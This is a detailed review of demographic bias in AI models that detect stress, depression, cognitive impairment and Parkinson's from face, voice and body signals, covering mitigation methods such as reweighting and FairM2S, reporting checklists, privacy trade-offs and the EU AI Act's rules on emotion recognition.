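Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues recorded video interviews with 73 people aged 18 to 65 for *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*. Clinicians judged that 51 had a current or recent mental health condition. The classifiers used facial expressions, voice, language and a pulse estimated from the video. Overall, they scored higher on men than on women, and higher on people aged 40 or over than on the younger majority. Education had a mixed effect. The largest differences were by race, with higher scores for white participants than for Asian or Black participants.

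Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the gender and age gaps. They compared scores across classifiers and 100 repetitions of cross-validation on the same 73 people, so the scores are not independent. Only 22 people had no condition, so if half of them were women, the women's false positive rate would be based on 11 people. The classifiers worked better for the men and older people in this study, but the study gives little reason to expect the same for other people.

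### Cognitive impairment

The most detailed results by sex and age come from Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*. They analysed recordings of 229 people describing a picture, 139 of whom had cognitive impairment. Their classifier used embeddings from the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0. They repeated the test on smaller samples, first with equal numbers of impaired and healthy people and then with equal numbers of women and men as well. Each result is an average over five random splits, with 30% of the people in the test set.

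| Sample | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | Specificity, women | Specificity, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 229 people | 83% | 76% | 68% | 86% |
| 180 people, diagnoses balanced | 80% | 69% | 72% | 85% |
| 156 people, diagnoses and gender balanced | 74% | 74% | 73% | 86% |

The classifier misclassified healthy women as impaired about twice as often as it did healthy men, although women made up 65% of the full sample. Balancing the data removed the gap in sensitivity but left a 13-point gap in specificity. Moving the threshold for women could reduce their false alarms but would probably also lower sensitivity, because the AUC was lower for women (0.77) than for men (0.82).

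Gulzar and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 represents women's speech less well because of the recordings used to train it. The AUC may also be higher for men because more of the impaired men had severe impairment, which is presumably easier to detect. In the balanced sample, 14 of the 39 impaired men had severe impairment, compared with five of the 39 impaired women. Differences in severity cannot explain the false alarms among healthy women, so the specificity gap is the stronger evidence of a problem.

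A specificity gap between women and men is likely but not established, and the AUC gap could easily be chance. The study reports the specificity gaps as significant, but its tests compared five overlapping splits of the same people. If each healthy person counts as one observation, the gap in the full sample is 18 points, with a 95% margin of about ±17. In the gender-balanced sample, which has 39 healthy women and 39 healthy men, it is 13 points, with a margin of ±18. The AUC gap is about 0.05, with a margin of roughly ±0.14.

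The age results depend on the measure. The AUC was 0.75 for people aged 65 or younger and 0.83 for older people. But in the two samples that were not balanced by gender, the classifier made more false alarms among the older people, most of whom were impaired. Gulzar and colleagues could not balance the sample by age because too few younger people had the disease. The younger group would be the oldest group in almost any stress dataset, so these results do not help predict how a stress model trained on students would perform on 60-year-olds.

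### Does the smaller group do worse?

If unequal numbers were the main cause of unequal accuracy, the group with fewer people in the data would usually have the worse result. The table lists the comparisons above that have a clear minority and a report of which group did better. It uses NISL2020 for Pahl and colleagues and the AUC for age in Gulzar and colleagues.

| Study | Comparison | Smaller group | Worse result |
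|---|---|---|---|
| Pahl and colleagues | Under 15 and 15–34 | Under 15 | 15–34 |
| Pahl and colleagues | Over 45 and 15–34 | Over 45 | Over 45 |
| Cheong and colleagues | Women and men | Men | Women |
| Estevez and colleagues | Women and men | Women | Women |
| Jiang and colleagues | Under 40 and 40 or over | 40 or over | Under 40 |
| Gulzar and colleagues | Women and men | Men | Women |
| Gulzar and colleagues | 65 or under and over 65 | 65 or under | 65 or under |

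The smaller group did worse in three of the seven comparisons. The table shows that the number of women and men in a dataset is a poor predictor of which sex a model will be less accurate for. It doesn't show that group size has no effect, because several of these differences could reverse with new participants, given the margins above. The cases where the smaller group did not do worse have other plausible explanations, such as sharper images of the children or more severe illness among the men.

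Models performed worse overall for women in all four clinical studies that report which gender had worse results, including that of Jiang and colleagues. But in the *Emo-bias* experiments, models did slightly better on women's speech, and in Smirnov and colleagues' much larger study of written posts, classifiers made more errors on men's posts. Because there are only four such clinical studies, all small or imprecise, their agreement could be a coincidence. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that a stress model will be less accurate for women in general.

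The case for expecting worse results in older adults is somewhat stronger. Pahl and colleagues found lower scores for people over 45 with both programs, and stress datasets contain almost nobody of that age. Jiang and colleagues found better results for older participants than for younger ones, but that dataset included adults up to 65.

A test for unequal accuracy should be able to find a gap in either direction, even in a dataset like StressID, where 72% of the participants are men and it makes sense to worry about women first. Cheong and colleagues point out that a developer who looked only at the number of men and women in D-Vlog would have given priority to men, who already had the better results.

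## What balanced data and fairness-aware training achieve

Researchers can respond to unequal accuracy by balancing the training data, changing how the model learns, or adjusting its predictions afterwards. For stress, there is one balancing experiment and one fairness-aware model. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of Parkinson's disease, wellbeing, emotion and cognitive impairment.

### StressID with equal numbers of women and men

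In the supplement to the StressID paper, Chaptoukaev and colleagues ran their baseline models on all 18 women and a random 18 of the 47 men. They averaged the results over five such draws.

| Signal | F1, all data | F1, balanced | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 70% | 65% |
| Voice | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 66% | 64% |
| Body sensors | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 72% | 62% |
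| All three | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 65% | 64% |

They conclude that more balanced datasets can improve performance, because several balanced models matched or beat the originals. The table supports this only weakly, since the two video ranges overlap (0.67 to 0.73 and 0.66 to 0.80) and accuracy fell in every row.

The balanced models differed in the tasks they used as well as the people. They used only tasks with all three signals, which excludes silent ones such as the breathing exercise and the relaxation video. A larger share of the remaining clips is probably labelled stressed, and that alone can raise F1. A rule that calls every clip stressed has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of clips labelled stressed. This gives 0.68 at 52% stressed, the share across all tasks, and 0.75 at 60%.

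Only 13 women seem to have both video and sound, so the sample was probably not 18 women and 18 men. A typical draw would have had usable recordings from about 13 women and 15 men. If the test sets held 10% of the participants, as in the supplement's other experiments, each contained three or four people.

Chaptoukaev and colleagues give no score by sex, so balancing the data could have improved or worsened the women's results. A better experiment would compare a sample of 18 women and 18 men with one of ten women and 26 men. Both samples have 36 people, and the second keeps the original mix of women and men, so any difference in the women's results would be easier to attribute to balance. Their experiment shows that the video and voice models lost little or no F1 when 29 men were removed, which suggests that those men's data added little.

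### A sex gap in balanced data

In *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech*, Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026) used 690 recordings of people holding an "aah". The recordings were split evenly between women and men, and also between people with and without Parkinson's. With WavLM embeddings, their classifier had an F1 of 83% for women and 54% for men. With four other sets of features, F1 was also higher for women, by 11 to 39 points.

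Age explains some of the gap between women and men. The women were 51 on average and the men 44. When Akhaddar and colleagues kept only people aged 50 to 70 and matched the average ages, 452 recordings remained, and the F1 scores were 61% for women and 52% for men. If F1 varies about as much as accuracy and each recording came from a different person, the margin of error on that nine-point gap is also about nine points. In two balanced datasets of 100 people, scores for both sexes were close to chance. In a third dataset, they were 65% for women and 58% for men.

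The men's scores were not significantly above chance in any of the datasets. This could be because a held vowel carries little sign of the disease in men, or because these models cannot detect it. Akhaddar and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results on which sex is easier to classify, so the direction of the gap may not hold in other data.

### What balancing can fix

Balancing the number of women and men stops the larger group from dominating the average loss. Also balancing the labels within each sex removes any advantage a model gets from detecting sex. When Hu and colleagues did this in a depression dataset, their first model predicted depression about equally often in women and men.

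Balancing the data does not fix labels that mean different things for different groups, or software that measures some faces badly. In the earlier pitch example, no single threshold worked for both sexes, however many women took part. Comparing each person's pitch with their own baseline solved the problem.

Reweighting can even do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects synthetic speech, reweighted training data that was already balanced by gender, and both of its models got worse. It makes sense to find the cause of a gap in accuracy before choosing a remedy.

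### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number. A common version compares how frequent a combination of group a and label y would be if the two were unrelated with how frequent it is:

weight = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Of the 128 people in SAVSD, 34 are women and 66 are stressed, so we would expect 17.5 stressed women if stress were unrelated to sex. There are 21, so each stressed woman gets a weight of 0.83. Each unstressed woman gets 1.27, each stressed man 1.08 and each unstressed man 0.93. With these weights, stressed people make up 52% of the total for each sex, and sex no longer predicts the label. Women still have only 27% of the total weight, so giving the sexes equal weight would take a further adjustment.

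The drawback of reweighting is that training depends more on a few people. If researchers gave all four combinations of sex and label equal total weight in the StressID speaking task, each of the four unstressed women would count seven times as much as each of the 28 stressed men.

Resampling changes the balance by repeating clips from the smaller group or dropping clips from the larger one. Repeating clips adds no new faces or voices and makes it easier for a model to memorise the few in the smaller group. Dropping clips leaves less real data for training, which is a serious problem when a dataset has only 65 people.

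Simple reweighting has worked well in larger emotion datasets. *EMO-Debias* (2025) compared 13 methods for reducing gender gaps in recognising emotion from speech. Among the eight that use gender labels, reweighting and a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss reduced every measured gap while lowering accuracy only slightly. The other five don't need gender labels, which would be useful for StressID because its standard download may not include participants' sex. Researchers would still need those labels to check whether a method had worked.

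### Mixing features within a group

MixFeat creates artificial examples by blending two real ones from the same group:

new features = λ × features of clip i + (1 − λ) × features of clip j

It draws a separate mixing weight, λ, for the face, the voice and the words. A new example could therefore combine a face mostly like one woman's with a voice mostly like another's, which might never occur in a real person. The method also only blends people already recorded, so mixing four women in their twenties cannot produce an example of a woman in her fifties.

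Cheong, Spitale and Gunes (2024), in *Small but Fair!*, tested MixFeat on recordings of wellbeing coaching, with a human coach in the smallest dataset and a robot in the other two. The models predicted whether people reported high or low positive emotion after a session, not whether they were stressed. These averages cover all the published models for each dataset:

| Participants | Sessions | Accuracy, before and after | Gender gap, before and after | Models with a smaller gap | Models with a larger gap |
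|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41 | 48%, 61% | 20, 14 points | 6 | 6 |
| 26 | 100 | 53%, 60% | 9, 9 points | 5 | 5 |
| 29 | 115 | 52%, 62% | 11, 6 points | 8 | 3 |

MixFeat raised accuracy more reliably than it reduced the gap. In the smallest dataset, the accuracy of one voice model rose from 0.54 to 0.81, but its gender gap widened from 0.27 to 0.31. In a network that combined all three signals, the gap fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The three datasets are not fully independent, because 12 of the 29 people in the last one had already worked with a robot coach in the earlier study.

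The gains in the smallest dataset may also be partly an artefact. *It's not Fair!*, an earlier paper by Cheong, Spitale and Gunes, reports that the voice model's accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.66 for women and from 0.71 to 0.97 for men. The original scores are consistent with 27 clips of women and 14 of men. The later scores are consistent with 29 of each, a total of 58, although only 41 sessions were usable. The test data therefore seem to include repeated or artificial clips, which could cause leakage between the training and test data. It is also unclear which gender did better, because the text counts seven men and four women, while the scores imply more clips of women.

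Cheong and colleagues argue that even a very small study should report a bias analysis, and their papers do reveal problems that can't be seen in overall accuracy. But with four people in one group, such an analysis can describe little beyond those four people.

### FairM2S and fairness terms in the loss

Another approach adds a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss. The most developed example for stress recognition is FairM2S, from Shelke and colleagues. It uses few-shot learning, which trains a model on many small practice tasks so it can adapt to a new task from a few labelled examples.

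In each practice task, the model first adapts to a small support set by reducing

loss = classification loss + γ × equalized odds gap + α × margin loss + β × smoothing loss

The constants γ, α and β set the strength of each term. Shelke and colleagues replace yes-or-no predictions with average predicted probabilities so that the equalized odds gap can be used in training. The margin loss pushes the average scores of stressed and unstressed people at least a fixed distance apart, and the smoothing term discourages overconfidence by treating a label of 1 as, for example, 0.9.

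FairM2S then checks the adapted model on 15 other examples and updates the starting point that all tasks share:

1. Calculate the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest. Do this for everyone together and for each gender.
2. Multiply each number in the overall gradient by a value between −1 and 1. A second network learns these values, with the aim of weakening unfair updates.
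3. Subtract the women's and men's gradients to get a disparity direction, d.
4. Remove the part of the masked gradient that points along d, and update the model with what remains.

The last step is called gradient projection:

g_fair = g − [(g · d) / (‖d‖² + ε)] × d

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model has two parameters, the women's gradient is (1, 3) and the men's is (3, 1). With women at 28% of the data, the overall gradient is (2.44, 1.56), and a small step against it lowers the men's loss about 25% more than the women's. The disparity direction is (−2, 2), and projection turns the gradient into (2, 2), which lowers both losses equally. Without the mask in step 2, the result would be the same whatever the share of women.

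This stops the larger group from dominating. But lowering both losses equally preserves any existing gap, so the equalized odds term has to close it. The women's gradient is also noisy, since 15 examples from the StressID subset would include about four women.

The equalized odds term has the same difficulty. With one example per class, the support set contains only one stressed person, so the sensitivity gap cannot be calculated. If three stressed people are drawn at random from StressID, there is a 42% chance that none is a woman. With five, the chance is 23%. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* also found that a fairness term performed poorly because small batches gave unstable estimates.

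#### Testing the headline result

Shelke and colleagues report 78.1% accuracy on StressID and an equal opportunity difference of 0.06. The table compares their results with the accuracy of labelling everyone as stressed.

| Dataset | Always "stressed" | Accuracy with 1, 3 and 5 examples per class | Equal opportunity difference with 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVSD | 52% | 61.5%, 60.3%, 60.3% | 0.060, 0.429, 0.012 |
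| StressID | 70% | 78.1%, 78.1%, 75.0% | 0.062, 0.104, 0.062 |
| AVD | 54% | 64.3%, 64.3%, 67.9% | 0.000, 0.150, 0.100 |

On StressID, FairM2S beats the useless rule of labelling everyone stressed by eight points. If the test set had 16 people, 11 of them stressed, as the published scores suggest, FairM2S correctly classified about 12.5 people on average, compared with 11 for the rule. The rule would also have a perfect equal opportunity difference of 0 and a perfect disparate impact of 1. False positive rates by gender would expose the rule's failure, but the paper doesn't report them.

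Shelke and colleagues say that FairM2S cut the equal opportunity difference on SAVSD by 80%. That is the drop from 0.060 with one example per class to 0.012 with five, and it leaves out the result for three, which was 0.429 ± 0.337. If that average comes from two runs, the differences were 19 and 67 percentage points. In all three datasets the difference was larger with three examples per class than with one, which contradicts the paper's statement that FairM2S improves or sustains fairness as examples are added.

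The accuracy figures are another sign that FairM2S had two runs rather than the five described. An average accuracy over five runs on 16 people has to be a multiple of 1/80, as every competing method's StressID accuracy is. FairM2S's 78.1% is not, but it matches the average of two runs that classified 12 and 13 people correctly.

There is still a case for FairM2S. It used the same basic network as its five competitors but was more accurate than all of them in all nine combinations of dataset and number of examples. No competitor exceeded 70% accuracy on StressID. Shelke and colleagues report that removing any one of the five added components worsened accuracy or fairness, and that the fairness gaps grew most without the equalized odds term or the mask. They argue, reasonably, that correcting a model after training is too late if it has already adapted to a biased support set.

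The evidence for better accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for smaller gender gaps. FairM2S had the smallest equal opportunity difference in three of the nine combinations and the largest in one. Tests this small can show large gaps by chance, so even a consistent lead on that measure would need to be confirmed on new participants.

### Adversarial training, thresholds and separate models

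Adversarial training tries to remove information about sex or age from a model's internal features. A second classifier tries to guess the person's group from those features, while the main model learns to make it fail:

total loss = loss on the main task − λ × loss of the group classifier

If λ is too high, the model may discard useful signs of stress that also reveal the speaker's sex, such as pitch. With few participants, the group classifier may also fail only because it had too few women to learn from. The method has performed poorly on speech. It raised one deepfake detector's error rate by about six percentage points with almost no gain in fairness, and *EMO-Debias* found that adversarial methods often reduced one gap while widening another.

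Group thresholds set a separate score for each group at which a person is classified as stressed. They can correct a badly placed threshold without retraining the model, but they require knowing each user's group and having enough people in each group to set its threshold. With only four unstressed women, for example, the measured false positive rate can change only in steps of 25%, so researchers could not aim for 20%. Hu and colleagues' counterfactual correction for depression detection is also applied at prediction time, and it moved the imbalance from one gender to the other.

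Separate models for women and men can learn different signs of stress, but each has less data. Akhaddar and colleagues tested this on their age-matched recordings. A model trained only on women had an F1 of 56% for women, compared with 61% after training on both sexes. For men, the F1 was 46% after training only on men and 52% after training on both sexes. None of the single-sex models did significantly better than chance. In StressID, a separate model for women would have at most 18 people to learn from.

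### A comparison on 2,058 speakers

*The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on recordings of 2,058 people aged 46 to 99 speaking English, Spanish or Mandarin. Two models classified each speaker as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. The sensitivities below are averages over the three classes, so guessing gives about 33%.

Both models initially scored about 46% for people aged 80 or over and roughly 80% for the youngest group, aged 46 to 65. The researchers tried creating more examples of older speakers by altering recordings, converting one person's voice into another's, and generating new speech from text. The best of these methods raised the oldest group's score to about 50% in each model. Reweighting raised it more, to 59% in the first model and 55% in the second. Combining reweighting with voice conversion raised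 it to 61% in the first model, still 16 points below the youngest group's score.

Separate thresholds raised the second model's sensitivity to 59% for the oldest group but lowered it to 68% for the youngest. Adversarial training barely changed the main gaps.

In the first model, reweighting also widened the gap in sensitivity between women and men from half a percentage point to ten. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 72% for women and from 57% to 62% for men. Anyone who looked only at the equal opportunity difference would reject this change, even though it raised sensitivity for both sexes.

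The dataset also had two problems that these methods could not solve. Every Mandarin speaker was labelled mildly impaired, so both models learned to predict mild impairment for anyone speaking Mandarin, and there were no healthy Mandarin speakers to weight more heavily. Over 90% of the Spanish recordings came from reading sentences aloud, which may reveal less about a person's thinking than describing a picture. A stress dataset would have a similar problem if all its older participants were recorded at rest.

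Even here, some results come from very few people. Detection of mild impairment in the oldest group rose from 12% to 32% in the first model, and the published percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people. Haghbin and colleagues report 95% intervals across five training runs, but these intervals don't include the uncertainty from testing so few people.

### Mitigation or more participants

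Reweighting takes only minutes, so it is worth trying on any skewed dataset. It is also often the only option, because researchers can't add people to a dataset that someone else recorded.

For a group planning its own study, recruiting more women looks more worthwhile than reweighting the data. A StressID session took about 50 minutes, so recording 29 more women, enough to match the 47 men, would have taken about 24 hours. The additional women would reduce the typical chance error in the women's average result by 38% and help with both training and testing. Reweighting would leave the same 18 women in the dataset, so researchers could not tell a modest improvement from luck.

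Cheong and colleagues also found that their models depended heavily on the size of the dataset, even after augmentation. In the Parkinson's study, more recordings were also associated with better results, though mainly for women. Men's scores stayed near chance even with 345 recordings of men, so adding participants will not help if the recordings contain little signal or the labels are poor.

The measured accuracy gap also depends on which people take part. *Only Subsets Matters* (2026) combined two debiasing steps in speech emotion recognition and found a small set of clips that remained hard to classify fairly, many of them from the same few speakers. If two such speakers are among 13 women, they could account for much of the gap, and only data from more women would show whether those two are unusual.

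The case for recruiting more participants is strongest for age. Haghbin and colleagues had hundreds of speakers over 80, but none of the methods they tried closed the gap. Most stress datasets include almost nobody over 50, so these methods have almost no data from older people to reweight, repeat or blend.

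## What to report, and what regulators require of health and wellbeing uses

Several of the figures above had to be worked out from published scores, including Hu and colleagues' error counts for depressed women and men, and the size of the test set that Shelke and colleagues used on StressID. A one-page table would have given these numbers directly.

Research on body sensors has the same problem. The review *Machine Learning, Physiological Signals, and Emotional Stress/Anxiety* (2025) assessed 113 studies on five points, including who took part and how the researchers tested their models. The reporting was too uneven to count how many studies were sound, and the review calls for a reporting guideline specific to this kind of research.

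### A minimum report for a small study

Nine items would cover most of what a reader needs.

1. The questions about sex, gender and age, with the answer options and who answered. In two of the wellbeing-coaching datasets that Cheong and colleagues used, participants stated their own gender. In the third, two annotators assigned it. The annotators agreed about everyone, but that shows only that they had the same impression. Both self-reported datasets also included a non-binary participant, while the analysis used two categories, so readers need to know how a study counted such answers.
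2. Participants and clips for every combination of sex, age band and label. Separate totals for sex and age cannot show whether all the older people were men.
3. Losses at each stage, by group, including refusals, broken recordings and exclusions. A small group can lose a quarter of its members to a faulty camera.
4. The source of the label, with the exact question or task, the period it covered and any cut-off. A gap found with one label may vanish with another.
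5. The split, with a list of which participant codes were in which fold. Others can then check for leakage and repeat the test on the same people.
6. True positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives for each group, with intervals that treat each participant as one unit. From these four counts a reader can calculate any of the yes-or-no measures.
7. The smallest gap that the test had a good chance of detecting. Without it, readers may take a non-significant gap as a sign of fairness.
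8. The groups that the study did not test, by name. "Nobody over 45" is more useful than "the sample was young".
9. The intended users. Recordings of students may be adequate for a student app and useless for an insurer's customers.

The sixth item is the most valuable because other researchers can combine the counts. If a typical study tests nine stressed women, 36 studies would supply the 325 or so women needed to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity, although differences in how the studies label stress would make their counts harder to combine.

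Exempting small studies from this reporting, on the grounds that it would mean little for them, would exempt about half of the field. Cheong and colleagues found that 40% to 60% of papers at recent conferences on affective computing and on human–robot interaction used small datasets, which they define as fewer than 40 people or 500 samples.

### StressID as a specimen

The next two tables apply the minimum report to StressID, with results for the speaking task. They use counts published by Chaptoukaev and colleagues and by Shelke and colleagues. An empty cell means the figure is missing, not zero.

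| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants recorded | 18 | 47 | 65 |
| Declined to release video | | | 3 |
| Damaged video or sound | | | 9 |
| Participants with video | | | 54 |
| Video clips, all tasks | | | 587 |
| Video clips labelled stressed | | | |
| Participants in the speaking-task test | 13 | 40 | 53 |
| Aged under 30 | | | |
| Aged 30–44 | | | |
| Aged 45 or over | | | |
| Labelled stressed | 9 | 28 | 37 |
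| Labelled unstressed | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Stressed, detected | | | |
| Stressed, missed | | | |
| Unstressed, called stressed | | | |
| Unstressed, called unstressed | | | |

| Item | Entry for StressID |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question on sex or gender | |
| Label | Self-rating from 0 to 10 after each task, with 5 or more counted as stressed |
| Split | Eight random splits by participant in the supplement, with 90% for training |
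| Smallest detectable gap, speaking task | About 46 points in sensitivity and 65 in false positive rate |
| Age groups not tested | |
| Intended users | Researchers only, under a non-commercial licence |

The detectable gaps assume 80% power, a sensitivity near 75% and a false positive rate near 20%. With a gap of 65 percentage points, the model would wrongly flag 20% of calm men and 85% of calm women. The test could therefore miss almost any difference in false positive rates that a real product is likely to have.

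StressID is better documented than most stress datasets. Its creators already have each participant's sex, age and ratings, so they could complete much of the first table without recording more people. Only the last four rows also require a model's predictions.

The supplement includes a one-page summary card, but its separate totals for sex and age do not show how many of the 18 women, if any, were over 35.

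### How this compares with existing guidance

Chaptoukaev and colleagues based their card partly on *Datasheets for Datasets*, in which Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions for anyone who releases data. The questions include whether the dataset identifies groups, for example by age or gender, how it does so, and how many people each group contains. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a counterpart for models, the model card. It states the intended uses and gives results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

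The other guidance comes from medicine and health research. Under the SAGER guidelines (2016), authors explain how they took sex and gender into account in the study design and report results separately by sex. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for papers about clinical prediction models, covers sample size, performance in key groups with confidence intervals, and whether researchers assessed the outcome the same way across groups.

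PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased and whether it applies to the people they care about. Under the STANDING Together recommendations (2024), those who create health datasets should document who is in the data and what its limits are, and those who use the datasets should check how a model performs for groups at risk of harm.

A small study can meet nearly all the requirements about description. Stating how a questionnaire worded its question on gender, or counting the women whose video failed, needs no extra resources. A small study can also report performance by group, as long as it gives the intervals next to the figures. If only four unstressed women took part, it can honestly report "one of four, 5% to 70%".

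Other requirements need data from outside the study. Data from students cannot show how a model performs on people over 60, and data from one laboratory cannot show whether a result holds with a different camera, stressor or country. Precise estimates for each group need hundreds of people. The report of a small study should list these points as untested, and reviewers should not reject it for leaving out work that only a much larger project could do.

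Studies that follow this guidance still need to report the smallest accuracy gap between groups that they could detect. TRIPOD+AI covers the sample size for the study as a whole, but a sample large enough to estimate overall accuracy can be far too small to compare women with men.

### The privacy objection

Publishing the full table could expose participants. If it shows only one woman over 50 in the speaking task, labelled stressed, a colleague who knows that she took part can learn how she rated herself, even if her face does not appear in the release.

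Suppressing small cells is a common answer, but readers can sometimes work out a hidden count from the other figures. If a study hides the count of four unstressed women but prints 12 unstressed men and 16 unstressed people in all, anyone can subtract to find it, so the study would have to hide a second figure too. Suppression also removes the numbers that show whether a group was large enough to test. Printing "fewer than five" is a reasonable compromise, because readers can see that the test was too weak without learning the exact count.

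In both the table and the underlying file, an age band such as 45–59 is enough to compare groups and reveals much less than a birth date. If a dataset has only three people over 45, even that band may be too narrow, and "45 or over" would be safer.

Controlled access is another option, and Chaptoukaev and colleagues already use it for StressID. Researchers sign a licence and receive a username and password. A file with sex and age bands could be shared with the same researchers on the same terms. However, copies can't be recalled once they are shared. Chaptoukaev and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw consent, but that withdrawal would not affect copies other researchers already had.

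If the data holder scores the predictions, it doesn't have to share the demographic file. A developer submits a prediction for each clip, and the data holder returns the four counts for women, men and each age band. A developer could still learn a participant's sex and age band by submitting a file that calls only that participant stressed and seeing which groups' counts rise. Limiting each developer to a few submissions, and asking for the model instead of a list of predictions, would make this harder.

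For most stress datasets, a public table with broad bands and scoring by the data holder looks like the best combination. It gives readers the counts they need and keeps individual answers with the people who collected them. Future studies could also ask for separate consent to share sex and age band. StressID participants chose only whether to release their identifying recordings, so they could not agree to share their sex and age band but not their video, or the reverse.

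### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated copy of the Act, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data includes facial images and other data that software derives from a person's body or behaviour.

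#### Does stress count as an emotion?

The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and shame but not stress. The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A company could argue that stress is closer to fatigue than to an emotion because it raises heart rate and cortisol.

The European Commission's published views make that argument weak. Its *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* take a broad view of emotions and rule out general monitoring of stress levels at work, which would make little sense if stress were outside the definition. They also give the example of an employer who uses measured stress levels to infer anxiety. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and only the courts can settle the question. Until they do, developers should assume that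 recognising stress from a face or voice is emotion recognition.

A system that reads only a written transcript is outside the definition, because text is not biometric data. A camera that checks whether a driver is falling asleep is also outside it. If the same camera also reported how stressed the driver was, it would probably fall within it.

#### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the workplace ban as covering job applicants, contractors and volunteers. In education, the ban would cover exam software that detects anxiety, and a language app that infers emotions if a school requires its students to use it.

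The exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic use requires a medical device with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Detecting burnout or depression among staff, or assessing their wellbeing, does not qualify. The safety exception could apply where a stressed worker might cause an accident with dangerous machinery or chemicals, but the employer could not use the data to judge performance.

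The employer's wellbeing app in the earlier example, which repeatedly flagged a calm 24-year-old man, would therefore probably be illegal in the EU even if it were equally accurate for everyone. The workplace ban would not apply to the insurer's website that reassured the 58-year-old nurse, because she used it as a customer.

The Act does not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, so university studies can continue. It also exempts most testing before a product goes on the market, but this second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which can include pilots.

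#### High-risk duties and their dates

Emotion recognition that is not banned is classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood. It would be high-risk even if nobody else saw the results. Having a clinician review the output would not change the classification, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. The Commission issued the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes them as non-binding but likely to become a benchmark for the authorities.

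The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026:

| Rule | Applies from | Before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
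| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

From those dates, Article 10 will require training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on. Providers, the companies that develop or sell a system, must also look for and correct biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Article 13 will require the instructions to include the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate.

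The Act sets no minimum number of women or older people in a dataset. A company that trained a stress test only on students and sold it to all adults would struggle to argue that its data were representative. It would have a better case if it limited the test to students, although the ban would stop a university from requiring its students to use it.

If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design, and new units of the same model can stay on sale. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A stress app launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the data rules for as long as its design stayed the same. This rewards companies for launching early and then leaving a model unchanged, even if later tests show that it works badly for older users.

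#### Using sensitive data to find bias

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of sensitive categories of data such as ethnicity and health. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that age and gender are not among these categories, although developers sometimes say that privacy law stops them from checking for bias. The ordinary rules on personal data still apply to age and gender, so a company needs a legal basis for keeping them and should keep no more than it needs.

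A stress label may count as health data, and a full bias test may also need to consider ethnicity or illness. For such cases the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act, which replaces an earlier provision limited to providers of high-risk systems. Providers may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if all of these conditions hold:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
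- the data are pseudonymised, secure, and barred from reuse for other purposes by technical limits
- only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data
- the provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- its records explain why using them was strictly necessary

The new article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems, but only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. It does not require those organisations to look for bias.

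The ban on passing the data to others makes scoring by the data holder more attractive, since an outside developer can get results by group without receiving the sensitive data. Once the data are deleted, nobody can repeat the test on a new version of the model, so the provider should keep the counts for each group and plan how to recruit another test sample.

### US rules

In the United States, the requirements for a stress product depend largely on whether it is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a device if its maker intends it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. Under its general wellness policy, which it revised in January 2026, the FDA takes a similarly light approach to low-risk products, including ones for managing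 stress.

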